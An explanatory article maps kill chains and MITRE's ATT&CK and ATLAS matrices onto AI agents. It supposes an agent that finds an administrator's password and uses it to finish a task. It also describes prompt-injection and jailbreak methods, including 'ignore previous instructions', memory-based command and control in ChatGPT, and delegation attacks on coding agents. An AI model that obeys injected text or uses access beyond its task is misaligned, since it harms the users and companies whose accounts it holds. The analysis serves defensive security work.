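# Kill-chain frameworks for compromised AI agents, and how lateral movement and pivoting map onto classic attack matrices

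## Kill chains, attack matrices and AI agents

In computer security, a kill chain is a model of an attack as a sequence of stages, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. An attack matrix is a table that lists attackers' goals as column headings and, under each, the methods attackers have used to reach it. Security teams have long used both to describe break-ins to company networks. Since 2025, researchers, companies and MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, have adapted them to AI agents. These agents are language models connected to tools, data and accounts, and they choose and carry out actions over several steps.

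The adaptations mostly concern compromised agents, which carry out an attacker's instructions while keeping their own legitimate accounts and permissions. Those permissions may cover mailboxes, file stores and other agents. Lateral movement means going from the first compromised system to further systems, accounts or agents. Pivoting means using a compromised system or agent to reach others. Both terms come from attacks on ordinary computer networks.

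### The intrusion kill chain

The phrase "kill chain" is military. US targeting doctrine divides an attack on a target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and a failure at any one of them interrupts the whole. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to intruders in a computer network. They worked for Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, and wrote about well-resourced groups that run intrusion campaigns over several years to steal economic, proprietary or national security information. Their chain has seven stages:

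1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines a remote access program with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in a file fit for sending, often a PDF or an Office document.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the file to the target. Lockheed Martin's response team most often saw email attachments, websites and USB drives between 2004 and 2010.
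4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually through a software flaw, though the attacker may also exploit the user.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, which gives the attacker persistence, a foothold that lasts.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now give it orders by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, typically collecting, encrypting and extracting data.

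Lateral movement has no stage of its own in the kill chain described by Hutchins and colleagues. They mention it under "actions on objectives", where an intruder may want the first machine only as a "hop point" to others.

An attacker has to complete every stage to reach the objective, so one effective countermeasure at any stage stops the attempt. Conventional incident response began only after exploitation, when the attacker had already completed more than half the stages. Hutchins and colleagues drew a grid that pairs each of the seven stages with six defensive actions (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy) and asked which cells a company could fill. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, and a patch denies it.

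Their evidence is three emails from March 2009. The first, sent to five people, carried a PDF that exploited a known flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had not yet patched. The next day, an email on a different subject arrived with the same exploit and backdoor. Almost three weeks later, a new sender emailed a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. A defence that looked only for known exploits would have missed it. But the attacker had reused the internet address behind the second email, the method of encrypting the hidden files, the backdoor and the control server, all of which the defenders had recorded. None of the three attempts reached actions on objectives.

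The case shows that breaking one link can stop an attempt, but not that it defeats the attacker, who came back twice within the month. The defence held because the attacker reused parts and because the defenders had analysed each blocked attempt to learn what its later stages would have contained. Hutchins and colleagues therefore recommend countermeasures at every stage, so that an attacker who replaces one component still faces the other countermeasures. The case is also one company's account of its own success against one type of attack. The argument assumes that attackers pass through the stages, but Microsoft observes in its introduction to the model that attackers have changed their methods and do not always follow every stage.

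### Tactics and techniques in ATT&CK

MITRE's matrix, ATT&CK, grew out of an exercise. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe how one team imitated known intruders inside a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network while another team tried to detect them, on the assumption that the intruder was already in. Both teams needed a common list of what intruders do. MITRE made the first version in 2013 and released it publicly in 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The part of the matrix that deals with company networks now holds 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. (Older texts count 14 tactics, because MITRE split one of them in two in April 2026.)

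A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is how the attacker pursues it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* illustrates the levels with stolen passwords. The tactic is Credential Access, one technique is extracting credentials from the operating system, and a sub-technique specifies which store the attacker extracts them from. Procedures are the specific ways real intruders have done this, including the software they used.

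ATT&CK differs from the kill chain in two ways that matter for AI agents. MITRE treats its tactics as unordered and does not expect all of them in any one intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way. A technique may also belong to several tactics at once. For example, an attacker who schedules a job on a machine may want to keep a foothold, gain higher permissions, or both. Analysts can therefore use the matrix to describe an intrusion without assuming that the attacker must pass any particular point.

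The other difference is the evidence behind each entry. MITRE draws its techniques largely from public reports of real incidents, and adds methods from security research that attackers seem likely to adopt. This excludes attacks that work only in theory, but it also means that the matrix lags behind real attacks. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. A technique's absence from the matrix is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses it, particularly for a technology as new as AI agents, for which MITRE keeps a separate matrix called ATLAS. MITRE also revises the columns. It added a tactic for sabotage, Impact, only in 2019, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had made the original focus on stolen information too narrow.

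A third model, the Unified Kill Chain, combines elements of the other two in a sequence of 18 stages. It comes from *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Pols's master's thesis at Leiden University. One of the stages is pivoting, which *Pivot Attack Classification for Cyber Threat Intelligence* defines, for networks, as a tunnel through one or more compromised internal machines that relays the attacker's commands to the last machine in the line.

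### One intrusion in both models

Suppose an attacker wants a company's contracts and starts with a clerk in its accounts department. The table lists each event with its stage in the Lockheed Martin chain and its ATT&CK tactic, following MITRE's definitions.

| Event | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds the clerk's name and address online | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
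| The attacker hides a remote access program in a false invoice | Weaponization | Resource Development |
| The invoice reaches the clerk by email | Delivery | Initial Access |
| The clerk opens it and the attacker's code runs | Exploitation | Execution |
| The code installs a backdoor that survives a restart | Installation | Persistence |
| The backdoor contacts the attacker's server | Command and control | Command and Control |
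| The attacker copies the clerk's saved password | Actions on objectives | Credential Access |
| The attacker looks for the place where the company keeps contracts | Actions on objectives | Discovery |
| The attacker signs in to the file server with the password | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| The attacker gathers the contracts | Actions on objectives | Collection |
| The attacker sends them out of the network | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

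The models correspond up to the sixth row. After that, the kill chain has one stage for five events, at least three of which a defender could detect separately. This difference in detail follows from the models' aims. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to detect attacks before the break-in, while MITRE set out to catch intruders who were already inside.

The attack is harder to stop if the email instead links to a fake login page, where the clerk types in the password, and the company allows staff to sign in from home. The attacker can then sign in without a backdoor or a control server, so countermeasures at the installation and command and control stages don't apply. ATT&CK lists this technique as the use of valid accounts. But employees sign in all day, and Strom and colleagues warn that the use of an account will rarely justify an alert without further context. A compromised AI agent puts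 the defender in much the same position, because it does everything through accounts it is supposed to have.

### The parts of an AI agent

Now suppose the company gives the clerk an agent to read incoming invoices, check them against the contracts and prepare payments. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. The model cannot open a file or send an email. At each step, it reads a limited stretch of text called the context window. This contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the clerk's request, a record of the steps so far and any material the agent has fetched.

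Tools connect the model to outside data and systems. A tool is a function, such as "search the mailbox" or "read this file", that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it. The software adds the result to the context window, and the model processes the whole context again and calls the next tool. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes that the software stores outside the context window and loads in later sessions.

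The agent gets into services such as the mailbox and the file server by presenting an access token, a digital key that represents the clerk's permission. Permission to act on someone's behalf is called delegated authority. Agents often connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets developers attach a new service without writing a new connection for it. In larger systems, an orchestrator, which may itself be an agent, divides a task among other agents. One agent's output then becomes part of another's input.

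The model chooses the agent's actions, and the agent's access tokens determine how far those actions reach. Anyone who can influence the model's choices can therefore use the tokens without stealing them.

### Instructions, data and prompt injection

An attacker can influence those choices because the context window is a single run of text. The system prompt, the clerk's request and the body of a stranger's invoice reach the model in the same form, and the model computes its continuation from all of them. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) call the inability to reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data a fundamental property of how language models are built. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this property by placing instructions in text, images or audio that the model reads, so that the model treats them as commands.

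Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Both attacks arise where a program mixes commands with data. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input. Language models have no separate channel for untrusted input. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt more weight and can put markers around untrusted text, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. But the model has only learned to follow the markers, and nothing enforces them. Developers also can't have the model ignore the contents of documents, because an agent that processes invoices has to act on the payment requests in them.

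Brodt and colleagues add two differences between SQL injection and prompt injection. SQL injection has a predictable outcome, whereas the same injected prompt may work once and fail the next time, so it is hard to show by testing that a defence holds. The damage from SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while the damage from prompt injection extends as far as the application's permissions and tools allow.

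In direct prompt injection, known since September 2022, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. Early examples just told the model to ignore its previous instructions. In indirect prompt injection, which appeared in 2023, the attacker targets the user by putting instructions in a web page, document, email or calendar invitation and waiting for the user's application to retrieve it. One poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Victims may not see the instructions, because attackers have hidden them in invisible characters and in text the same colour as its background.

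Indirect injection is the greater concern for agents because much of their work involves fetching outside material. The clerk's agent would read a poisoned invoice without the clerk opening anything. Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker who wants something plainly harmful must also overcome that training. But Brodt and colleagues, whose kill chain treats injection as only the entry stage, note that injection alone may be enough if the instructions ask for an action the agent would also perform in normal use, such as forwarding a file.

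### Attacked agents, attackers' agents and agents that overstep

Suppose the company discovers that an agent has read the contracts on the file server and copied them somewhere they should not be. The server's log shows a valid account taking a permitted action, and three different events could have produced this entry.

In one case, somebody attacks the company's agent, for instance through a poisoned invoice. This is a compromised agent in the strict sense. The attacker never signs in to anything, and the evidence is in the text the agent read, which the company may not have kept.

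In another case, the agent belongs to the attacker, who uses it against the company's network in place of a human intruder or alongside one. The agent is doing what its operator wants, with no injection involved. The company need not use AI at all. Its defenders face the events in the table above, perhaps at greater speed, and ATT&CK describes them without much change. MITRE's October 2026 release includes a campaign against Mexican government infrastructure that MITRE calls AI-assisted, which could mean anything from an agent running the intrusion to a person asking a chatbot for help.

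There may also have been no attacker. An agent doing an ordinary task may be denied access to a folder, find an administrator's password in a configuration file and use it to finish the job. In the log, this looks like Credential Access followed by Lateral Movement. But a tactic is by definition an adversary's goal, and Strom and colleagues limit ATT&CK to external adversaries. The kill chain fits even less well, because nobody selected a target, built a weapon or delivered it. Countermeasures against those early stages cannot help here, so the company has to limit what the agent's accounts can reach and monitor what the agent does with them.

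## The kill chains written for AI agents

The Lockheed Martin stages are a poor fit for an attack on the clerk's agent. A poisoned invoice doesn't have to exploit a software flaw, the attacker may install nothing, and the agent may do all the damage without contacting the attacker's server. Two groups have therefore written kill chains for attacks on applications built around a language model. NVIDIA, an AI chipmaker with a team that attacks AI applications to test them, published the first in September 2025 in *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*. Brodt and colleagues published the other, the promptware kill chain, in two versions in early 2026.

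They use "promptware" for what they regard as a new class of malware. They define it as any input, whether text, images, audio or another form, given to an application to exploit its language model and do harm with the application's permissions. On this view, a malicious program can be a passage of English that the victim's language model runs.

The January version of the chain had five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. In February, Brodt and colleagues added reconnaissance and a separate stage for command and control, which they had earlier treated as the most advanced form of persistence. The table pairs each of the seven stages with its counterpart in an ordinary network intrusion.

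| Stage | In a company network | In an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker gets code running on a first machine | The attacker's text enters the context window |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker goes from an ordinary account to an administrator's | The attacker gets the model to do what its training taught it to refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The attacker researches the target before breaking in | The injected prompt gets the model to reveal its tools, data and connected services |
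| Persistence | A backdoor survives a restart | The prompt stays in a store from which the agent will load it again |
| Command and control | The backdoor fetches orders from the attacker's server | The agent fetches new instructions from a page the attacker controls |
| Lateral movement | The attacker goes on to other machines and accounts | The attack spreads to other users, devices or applications |
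| Actions on objective | The attacker steals, encrypts or destroys data | The agent uses its tools for the attacker, for example to send out files or money |

### Access, refusal and reconnaissance

An attacker gains initial access through prompt injection, which gives them less than a foothold on a computer would, because the model may overlook the injected text or refuse to follow it. Many applications also filter the model's inputs and outputs. Brodt and colleagues compare these filters to software that looks for known attack patterns, and new wording can get past them.

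If the model would refuse the request, the attacker needs the next stage, privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues equate this with jailbreaking, overcoming the training that makes a model refuse. In early jailbreaks, attackers told the model to disregard its instructions or play a character without rules. Later, they disguised the request in unusual encodings that filters missed but the model could still read. Researchers also used automated search to find strings of characters that overcame this training in models from several companies.

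Another method works only on agents. Some developers limit the tools an agent may call while it handles untrusted text, so attackers write instructions that take effect later, when the user types an ordinary word and the limit no longer applies. Brodt and colleagues call this delayed tool invocation and count it as privilege escalation too.

Reconnaissance is the first step in the Lockheed Martin chain, and people carry it out. In an article for the website Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues place it after access and jailbreaking, when the injected prompt gets the model to describe what it can reach. An attacker who sends the clerk's company a poisoned invoice may not know whether the agent can read contracts, but can use the prompt to tell the agent to check its own tools and then pick the most valuable thing it finds. The same prompt can therefore work on many victims, as long as the model can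 reason about its own situation.

The attacker still has to do some research before gaining access, at least enough to learn that the company's agent reads invoices, but the promptware chain has no stage for that work. Its reconnaissance stage corresponds more closely to the ATT&CK tactic Discovery, in which an intruder who is already inside explores the environment.

### Two kinds of persistence

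A language model keeps nothing between runs, so an injected prompt lasts only if it is stored somewhere the agent will read again. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two cases by what causes the agent to reread the prompt.

Many agents search a store of documents or emails for passages similar to the user's request and add the results to the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In retrieval-dependent persistence, a poisoned email stays in that store and has no effect until a search returns it. The clerk might ask about that supplier tomorrow or never. Searches also tend to favour recent material, so the email becomes less likely to be returned as new messages arrive.

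Retrieval-independent persistence uses the agent's long-term memory, which the software loads into every session whatever the user asks. In a 2024 demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a shared document, and instructions in the document made ChatGPT save the attacker's text as a memory. ChatGPT then included that text in every new conversation with the user.

Only the second kind looks much like a backdoor. With the first, the attacker may take no separate step to persist, because an email stays in a mailbox unless somebody deletes it. Brodt and colleagues still count this as persistence, and five of the seven cases in their January table are of this kind. In those five, the persistence entry describes how the application stores data more than anything the attacker did to stay.

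### Command and control through ChatGPT's memory

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated command and control through a language model, which he described in *AI Domination* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The attack began when a user had ChatGPT open a GitHub page. Instructions on the page made ChatGPT save a standing instruction to its long-term memory. From then on, whenever the user started a new conversation, ChatGPT opened another GitHub page, read the attacker's latest instruction and carried it out. Rehberger had planned one check a day but made the checks more frequent for the demonstration.

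ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already opened, so it would have missed any later changes to them. Rehberger's standing order therefore included a counter that ChatGPT increased at each check, so that it always opened a page it had not yet seen. OpenAI also restricted which sites ChatGPT would open when injected text might be directing it, but allowed GitHub.

One of Rehberger's orders changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Another made ChatGPT generate a picture of the user, which reflected false memories that earlier orders had planted. Getting data out was harder, because people who post on GitHub cannot see its record of visits. Rehberger found another permitted site where account holders could read such a record, and had ChatGPT include the user's data in its requests to that site. He disclosed the work to OpenAI in early October 2024.

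A defender would find evidence of this attack in different places than in the network case. An ordinary backdoor is a program on a machine, and its traffic often goes to an address that the company has no other reason to contact. Rehberger's equivalent was a note in ChatGPT's memory, and the instructions came from a site that few software companies could block.

Command and control depends on persistence in the promptware chain, because the order to check for new instructions has to survive until the next check. Rehberger's attack fits this better than Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot in which Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from an attacker's server within a single session. Brodt and colleagues record Reprompt's persistence as lasting for the session. If persistence has to outlast the session, Reprompt had command and control without it. It fits the dependency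 only under their broader definition, which includes anything that lasts beyond a single run of the model.

These are the only two cases they found of command and control through prompts. In several other attacks, including one against the coding agent Devin, the injected prompt got the agent to run code that installed conventional remote-control software. After that, the control channel did not involve the language model, so defenders could look for the channel as they would in any other intrusion.

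### Which stages an attack needs

Brodt and colleagues work through an attack on Google's assistant that one of them, Nassi, demonstrated with other researchers in August 2025. The attacker put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the title entered the assistant's context window. The instructions told the assistant to wait until the victim typed a common word and then open Zoom, which streamed video of the victim to the attacker.

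Brodt and colleagues count five stages in this attack. The invitation gave access, the instructions changed how the assistant interpreted its role (privilege escalation), and the calendar entry remained available for later searches (persistence). Opening Zoom from a calendar entry was lateral movement, and the video was the objective. The attack had no reconnaissance or command-and-control stage.

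An attack can succeed with two stages missing because the attacker always needs access and always has an objective, but every stage between them is optional. Jailbreaking is unnecessary when the agent would carry out the request anyway, persistence is unnecessary for a single theft, and the Lawfare article describes command and control as not strictly required. Brodt and colleagues also accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time.

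This weakens the comparison with the Lockheed Martin chain, in which the attacker must complete every stage. An attacker who wants one file from the clerk's agent can skip most of the promptware stages and still succeed, and countermeasures at the skipped stages have no effect. In this respect, the promptware chain is more like ATT&CK, a list of goals in a typical order.

The damage done in the last stage depends on the application. Brodt and colleagues name three factors: which tools the agent has, what its permissions cover, and whether a person has to approve its actions. Even an attacker with complete control of an agent cannot use it to move money if it can only report account balances. If the agent can sign transactions, the attacker can try to move money, and is more likely to succeed when no person has to confirm each payment.

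### NVIDIA's chain and its loop

NVIDIA's chain has five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. Recon comes first, as in traditional kill chains. The attacker probes the application, studies its error messages and documentation, and works out how outside text can reach the model. The promptware chain leaves out this research.

NVIDIA then splits what Brodt and colleagues call initial access into two stages, poisoning and hijacking. In poisoning, the attacker places malicious input where the model will later process it. Hijacking begins when the model processes that input and its output starts to serve the attacker. The split is useful because days or weeks can pass between the two stages, and a poisoned document does no harm until a model reads it. NVIDIA's kill chain has no separate stage for privilege escalation, so if the attack has to override the model's training, that counts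 as part of hijacking.

NVIDIA also defines persistence more broadly. It includes text that stays in the current conversation, entries in the memory kept for a single user, poisoned documents in stores that several users share, and the agent's own plan. An agent working through a long task keeps a record of its goals, and an attacker who changes those goals can influence every later step without storing anything elsewhere.

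The part written specifically for agents is a loop called iterate/pivot, which leads from persist back to poison in NVIDIA's diagram. A hijacked agent can write data as well as read it, so it can poison more data sources, which may then hijack other users' sessions. It can also rewrite its own goals and fetch new instructions from the attacker at each turn (command and control). Each pass through the loop may give the attacker access to more data and more users.

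The loop represents repetition better than a straight sequence does. Suppose the clerk's agent adds a poisoned note to the company's shared supplier file, and a colleague's agent reads it the next morning. In the promptware chain, this is lateral movement followed by a new initial access in another agent, and the diagram ends before the second attack begins. In NVIDIA's chain, it is one turn of the loop. The loop is less precise, however, because it groups lateral movement, changed goals and command and control under one heading, although they can occur separately and leave different evidence.

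NVIDIA's worked example supports five stages of its kill chain but does not test the sixth, the iterate/pivot loop proposed for agents. In the example, an application answers questions from a database that also takes in posts from a public forum. The attacker uses invisible characters to hide a prompt in a forum post, which the application adds to its database. When another user asks about the same topic, the model reads the post and encodes internal documents into its reply. The user's browser then loads the reply and sends the data to the attacker's server. The attack persists automatically because the post stays in the database. NVIDIA notes that the attack does not use iterate/pivot, because the application follows a fixed series of steps.

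Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* shortens the sequence further, to four steps. According to the company, command and control and lateral movement both happen as an agent makes one tool call after another. Pillar Security sells AI security products and based the template on attacks its own staff carried out. The template describes a fast attack within one session well, but it is less useful for finding out whether the attacker left something in the agent's memory.

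### Is jailbreaking a form of privilege escalation?

The promptware chain treats jailbreaking as privilege escalation, which is the hardest of its equivalences to defend. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no user accounts or administrator rights in the conventional sense. They define a model's privilege by how readily it uses abilities it was trained to withhold. Their Lawfare article compares a jailbreak to an intruder moving from a standard user account to an administrator's.

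Jailbreaking resembles privilege escalation in that an attacker can get more out of a jailbroken model than out of one that refuses. But jailbreaking an agent does not change its access tokens, so it can open only the files it could open before, whereas an intruder who becomes an administrator can open files that the operating system would otherwise have blocked. A defender who looks for privilege escalation in the usual logs will therefore find no sign of the jailbreak.

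The stage is also hard to separate from the one before it. Brodt and colleagues give the command to ignore previous instructions as an early example of prompt injection and again as the first jailbreaking technique. Their January table lists "instruction override" under privilege escalation for four of the seven cases. For the attack through the calendar invitation, the entry changes from delayed tool invocation in January to social engineering in February. The February table has an entry under privilege escalation for 33 of its 36 cases, but Brodt and colleagues label only two of those as jailbreaks. Entries such as "control bypass" suggest that the column has come to hold whatever made the injection work.

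*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of privilege escalation, one that examines the software around the model. That software labels each piece of text in the context window with its source, and developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. The paper reduces these labels to three levels. Text that a tool returns, such as the contents of a file, has the lowest level, user messages have the middle one, and the system prompt and similar standing instructions have the highest.

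Each piece of content, c, first enters the agent at a privilege level, P(c). The software may later copy it into a new context and assign it a level again, P_har(c). Privilege escalation has occurred when P_har(c) > P(c).

An agent's ordinary operation can give a stranger's text the standing of a user's request. Suppose an agent is setting up a software project and reads a stranger's file that recommends handing part of the job to a second agent. If the agent follows the recommendation, the software running the agents starts the second one and presents the task to it as a message from the user, although the user never wrote it.

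He and colleagues first tried this on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A file contained an instruction to start a server with an obvious backdoor. Codex inspected the code and refused. When the main agent passed the request to a second agent running the same model, the second agent started the server. Codex can also have a model review risky actions before they run. The reviewer correctly rated this one as high risk, but approved it on the grounds that the user had explicitly asked for it.

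They then tested 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, on six coding agents. Three of the six also offer automatic review, which made nine configurations. For comparison, they tried three known attack methods that leave the malicious text at the lowest level, with ten attempts for each. Without review, the best of these achieved seven objectives on Gemini CLI, one each on Qwen Code and OpenCode, and none on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. With review, none succeeded. Passing the task to a second agent achieved all 13 objectives in all nine configurations.

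Those totals count an objective as achieved if any of up to ten attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 32 per cent on Claude Code without review to 100 per cent on Codex. Most failures came before the text had risen a level. Once it had, the attack succeeded in 97 per cent of cases on average. Scheduled tasks and stored goals gave the same result as a second agent in the four combinations He and colleagues tried, because the software later presents both to the model as user messages.

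In a further experiment, the attacker raised the text to the highest level by getting the main agent to install a helper agent whose standing instructions the attacker had written. When those instructions openly contained the harmful code, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, none of them on Claude Code. It succeeded in all 117 when the instructions only pointed to a separate script. Raising text to a higher level therefore does not make a model obey everything, and concealment accounts for part of the success.

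The comparison with the older methods also has a weakness, because the higher level was one of several things that changed. He and colleagues worded the attacks differently, and they chose a less direct approach for Claude Code because it tended to scrutinise the direct one. The second agent also received a bare command, without the context in which the main agent had judged the request. The paired test on Codex is a closer comparison, but it is a single case. He and colleagues also say that their attack does not rely on prompt injection, but a file written by a stranger still has to get the main agent to delegate the task. Most researchers would call that an indirect prompt injection.

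Even with these reservations, their mechanism is much closer to what network defenders mean by privilege escalation, because software gives a piece of content a rank it did not have before. The software could record when this happens, and developers could try to prevent it by tracking where text came from. The mechanism also shows that an attacker may not need a jailbreak to get past a refusal. In the Codex test, the second agent handled the content as it was trained to handle a user's request.

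An agent can also exceed its authority without any change of rank. The clerk's agent may read contracts, because it has to check invoices against them, and it may send emails, because it has to query suppliers. If it reads a contract and emails it to a stranger, it has gone outside its task even though its permissions allow each call. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats harm from combinations of authorised actions as one of three properties that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on plain language models. The programmer Simon Willison gives a related warning, taken up by Brodt and colleagues, that data theft is a risk wherever an application has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

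The evidence for this is weaker than for raised instructions. Chu classified all 116 reviewed papers alone, and the claim about combined actions is a general description with no count of how often they occur. Calling this privilege escalation would stretch the term, since the agent gains no new permission. It resembles the misuse of a valid account, where genuine permissions are used for the wrong purpose.

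A defender would have to look for these events in different places. Evidence of a jailbreak is in the text the model read, and evidence of a raised instruction is in the agent's software. Combined calls can be detected only by comparing the sequence of calls with the task. A single "privilege escalation" column hides these differences, and the name fits the raised instruction best.

### The 36 cases

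The February version of the promptware paper includes a table of 36 cases from 2023 to January 2026, with an entry for each stage. Brodt and colleagues do not explain how they chose the cases. The counts below come from their summary.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Two stages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three stages | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Four stages | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
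| Five stages | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| With persistence | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| With lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| With command and control through prompts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Reconnaissance appears in one case, and no case has more than five stages. In January, Brodt and colleagues wrote that several studies had already demonstrated the complete promptware chain, which then had five stages. The chain now has seven, and no known attack completes all of them.

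The paper puts the number of cases with four or more stages at 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction. Both totals are wrong, because the counts in the summary add up to 22, with seven from 2024 and 15 from 2025–26. The introduction seems to give the 2025–26 count as the total.

An attack with four stages may also be simpler than it sounds. Access, an objective and an entry under privilege escalation already make three, and 33 cases have a privilege escalation entry. A poisoned email that stays in a mailbox can count as the fourth. Leaving out the doubtful column reduces the number of cases with four or more stages from 22 to between 9 and 12.

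Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown longer and that persistence and lateral movement are now standard parts of them. This is plausible, but the numbers support it only modestly. The share of cases with at least four stages rose from seven of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in 2025–26. Persistence rose from half of cases to 57 per cent, and lateral movement from a quarter to 38 per cent, so most cases still did not include lateral movement. The sharpest contrast is with 2023, for which there are only three cases. The group does not state how it selected cases, so a rise could also mean that researchers had begun to look for longer attacks, or that the group found those more interesting to include.

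The table also doesn't separate demonstrations from real attacks, although Brodt and colleagues refer to all 36 as incidents. Nearly all the works they cite are reports by researchers who built an attack to expose a weakness, and about a dozen are by Rehberger. One of the nine cases with five stages is ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT developed by the security company Radware. Radware reported it to OpenAI in September 2025, and SecurityWeek says OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

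The paper's references mention only three thefts that involved an AI application. In November 2024, somebody obtained about $47,000 in cryptocurrency from an agent called Freysa on the 482nd attempt. A newspaper's tests of ChatGPT's search tool are linked to another theft of cryptocurrency. In early 2025, an attacker took about $105,000 from the trading agent AiXBT by getting into its control panel and entering commands there, rather than by planting text for the agent to find. Even if the table includes all three, at least 33 of the 36 cases appear to be demonstrations. These show that the stages are technically possible against real products, but not which stages criminals use. MITRE prefers evidence of criminals' actual use for ATT&CK.

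Krebs on Security (2026) reports a clearer example of a real attack, which is not among the 36. It began with a prompt injection against Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers had set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports. It ended with thousands of computers running a rogue copy of OpenClaw, another AI agent, which had full access to each system and was installed without the owners' consent. Krebs on Security classes this as a supply chain attack, in which victims receive the unwanted program through software they already trust. The prompt injection gave the attackers initial access, but the attack reached most of its victims by a method much older than language models.

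## AI agents in MITRE's ATLAS and ATT&CK matrices

The kill chains for AI agents come from a research group and a few companies. MITRE covers much of the same material in ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK but covers attacks that involve AI, including methods that so far only researchers have used. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data for the July 2026 release, contains 16 tactics and about 100 techniques.

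### What ATLAS takes from ATT&CK

Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics correspond to ATT&CK tactics, and MITRE links each to its counterpart. All the names match except Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into two tactics in ATT&CK in April 2026. MITRE has adapted most of the definitions to AI. In Collection, for example, the attacker gathers "AI artifacts and other related information", and the likely sources include stores of trained models.

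MITRE added the other two tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. In AI Model Access, the attacker tries to get access to the model, which can mean full knowledge of its internals, the ability to query it, or just the use of a product that contains it. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares an attack on that particular model, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on. Both tactics suit an older kind of attack, in which the attacker looks for inputs that a model will misjudge, such as a malicious file that an AI-based virus scanner accepts as harmless. They matter less for the clerk's agent, because anyone who can send the company an invoice already has indirect access to the model.

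MITRE wrote many of the shared tactic definitions before agents were common, and some no longer fit the techniques listed under them. Its 2022 definition of Execution refers to running malicious code, but MITRE also lists prompt injection under that tactic, and an injected prompt need not contain any code. In defining Persistence, MITRE mentions poisoned training data and altered models but not an agent's memory, although attackers leave instructions there in several of the newer techniques. An analyst therefore has to read the techniques under a tactic to learn what it covers.

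### When ATLAS had a lateral movement tactic

Lateral Movement and Command and Control were both removed from ATLAS and later restored. MITRE's launch notes, *June 2021* (2021), give a count of 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from version 9 of ATT&CK's matrix for company networks. That matrix had 14 tactics at the time, so both tactics must have been among them. The count was the same in MITRE's *October 2021* (2021).

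MITRE later replaced the imported tactics with its own versions in stages. Ten of the current tactics have a creation date of 24 January 2022. MITRE created Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control on 11 April 2024, and Lateral Movement on 27 October 2025. The table's numbers for January 2022 to April 2024 are calculated from these dates, on the assumption that MITRE removed all the imported versions in January 2022.

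| Date | Tactics | Lateral Movement | Command and Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and October 2021 | 16 | Present | Present |
| January 2022 | 12 | Absent | Absent |
| October 2023 | 14 | Absent | Absent |
| April 2024 | 15 | Absent | Present |
| September 2025 | 15 | Absent | Present |
| November 2025 | 16 | Present | Present |
| July 2026 | 16 | Present | Present |

The evidence for the later rows is stronger. MITRE counted 15 tactics in its notes for September 2025, which matches today's list without Lateral Movement. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, reports that the count rose to 16 in November 2025.

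ATLAS already had a lateral movement tactic when some 2026 write-ups claimed it had none. It had apparently lacked one for almost four years. Anyone who used ATLAS to describe an attack in mid-2025 had no column for an agent's move from a mailbox to a file server, so the lack of such an entry in an analysis from that time does not mean that the attacker stayed in one place.

### Techniques for agents

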